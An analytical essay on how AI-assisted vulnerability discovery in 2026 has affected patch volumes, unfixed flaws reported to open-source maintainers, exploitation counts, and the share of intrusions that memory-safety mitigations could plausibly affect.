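Software makers are fixing flaws much faster than they were two years ago. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft credited language models for the volume.

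For most Windows users, 1,400 fixes are no harder to install than 100, because they arrive together in a few updates. For companies that test updates before installing them, more fixes mean more that could go wrong. Each fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. At the 2–3% exploitation rate that BornCity reported for Microsoft before 2019, attackers would exploit 28 to 42 of the flaws fixed in October, while Google counted an average of about 18 exploited flaws a month across all software in 2026. The real number is likely to be lower, because attackers probably don't need so many ways into the same products.

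Open-source projects have more trouble keeping up. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, in a critical review, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of these flaws therefore had a recorded fix. In April, Carlini and colleagues put the share at under 1%, but they counted potential vulnerabilities, many of which Anthropic hadn't yet reported to anyone.

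The ledger probably undercounts repairs. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck had linked 442 CVE entries to Anthropic by 9 November, twice the number of flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, and maintainers usually publish an entry when they have a fix ready. Earlier in the year, VulnCheck had complained that Anthropic wasn't updating the ledger, even though more than 150 findings had passed their disclosure deadlines.

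Even if the true number of fixes were twice as high, more than nine in ten of the reported flaws would remain unfixed. The danger depends on whether attackers find the same flaws. By mid-2026, VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on only one of Anthropic's published findings, and it thought that giving defenders access to the best models was more likely to help them than to help attackers. But VulnCheck could check only public flaws. An attacker who independently finds one of the thousands of unfixed flaws has a zero-day, and neither the maintainer nor Anthropic may notice its use.

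### What the counts leave out

All these figures depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. Patchstack and Wordfence, two WordPress security companies, were the first to report 90 of the 495 exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for the first half of 2026. VulnCheck links much of the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 to such companies issuing more CVE numbers for WordPress plugins. Part of that rise may therefore reflect closer observation of these plugins.

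CISA's catalogue, the best-known official list, is much shorter. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA's catalogue contained only 12 of those. An organisation that patches only what CISA lists would have missed the other 49. In early December, the catalogue contained none of the OpenEMR flaws.

Attacks on a few chosen victims are the hardest to count, as they were in Microsoft's older figures. If AI has made exploits for such attacks cheaper to build, the effect could stay hidden for years, as many of the zero-days in RAND's study did.

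Investigators also can't easily tell whether an attacker used AI, because a working exploit looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operators were careless, and more careful groups may use similar tools unnoticed. Investigators can also make the opposite mistake, attributing an attack soon after disclosure to AI when a skilled person worked through the night to write the exploit.

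Reporting delays matter especially in 2026, because most of the growth in disclosures came after the spring. In VulnCheck's data, 61% of exploited flaws had been public for more than a month before any evidence of exploitation appeared. The true delay is probably longer, because there are now so many more recent flaws that they are over-represented in the data. Attackers may not exploit many of the flaws published in July and August until 2027, and VulnCheck says it is too early to know whether exploitation will grow as fast as disclosure.

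### How many intrusions could mitigations stop?

Exploits are an important way into organisations, but far from the only one. Czarniak reports that exploits were the most common starting point in the intrusions Mandiant investigated last year, though not necessarily in a majority of them. If attackers commonly used five methods, the leading one could account for little more than a fifth of intrusions. Google's November report also describes stolen passwords and unpatched systems as the usual ways in, even for attackers with AI frameworks.

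Most exploits in these attacks don't corrupt memory. A third of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's data were in content management systems such as WordPress, whose plugins are mostly written in PHP. A mistake in a plugin may let an attacker upload a file or read a database, but it rarely lets anyone overwrite a return address. The OpenEMR flaws, which included unsafe database queries and missing access checks, didn't involve memory corruption either.

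In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, Verma (2026), of the security company Securin, compared 186 flaws found by AI with 1,654 flaws from 2026 that had weaponised exploits. Memory corruption was six times rarer in the second group. As a rough limit, memory errors could make up at most about 17% of the flaws with weaponised exploits, even if all the AI-found flaws were memory errors. If half of them were, the share would be about 8%.

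If a third of intrusions begin with an exploit (an assumed figure) and 17% of those exploits corrupt memory, memory protections could affect the first step of about 6% of intrusions. If only 8% of the exploits corrupt memory, that share falls below 3%. Stronger mitigations would not change how the remaining intrusions begin, however difficult they made memory corruption.

This estimate counts each flaw equally, but attackers use some far more than others. A single memory error in a popular firewall can lead to hundreds of break-ins, and VulnCheck found that attackers continued to target such equipment heavily. The estimate also covers only the first step of an intrusion. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may still need a kernel exploit to take over the machine, and KASLR or memory tagging can hinder that exploit. A share of corporate intrusions is also largely irrelevant to people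 targeted by spyware, whose attackers depend heavily on memory corruption.

Mitigations may also partly explain the low share, since the 6% leaves out attackers whom earlier protections drove to other methods. If those attackers return to memory errors, AI is discovering plenty of new ones for them to exploit. Verma warns that attackers may next weaponise the flaws AI finds today, and reports that AI-found memory errors are already being exploited sooner. A rising share of memory corruption in real attacks would therefore be an early sign that mitigations are losing ground, and would probably appear before any change in the total number of exploited flaws.
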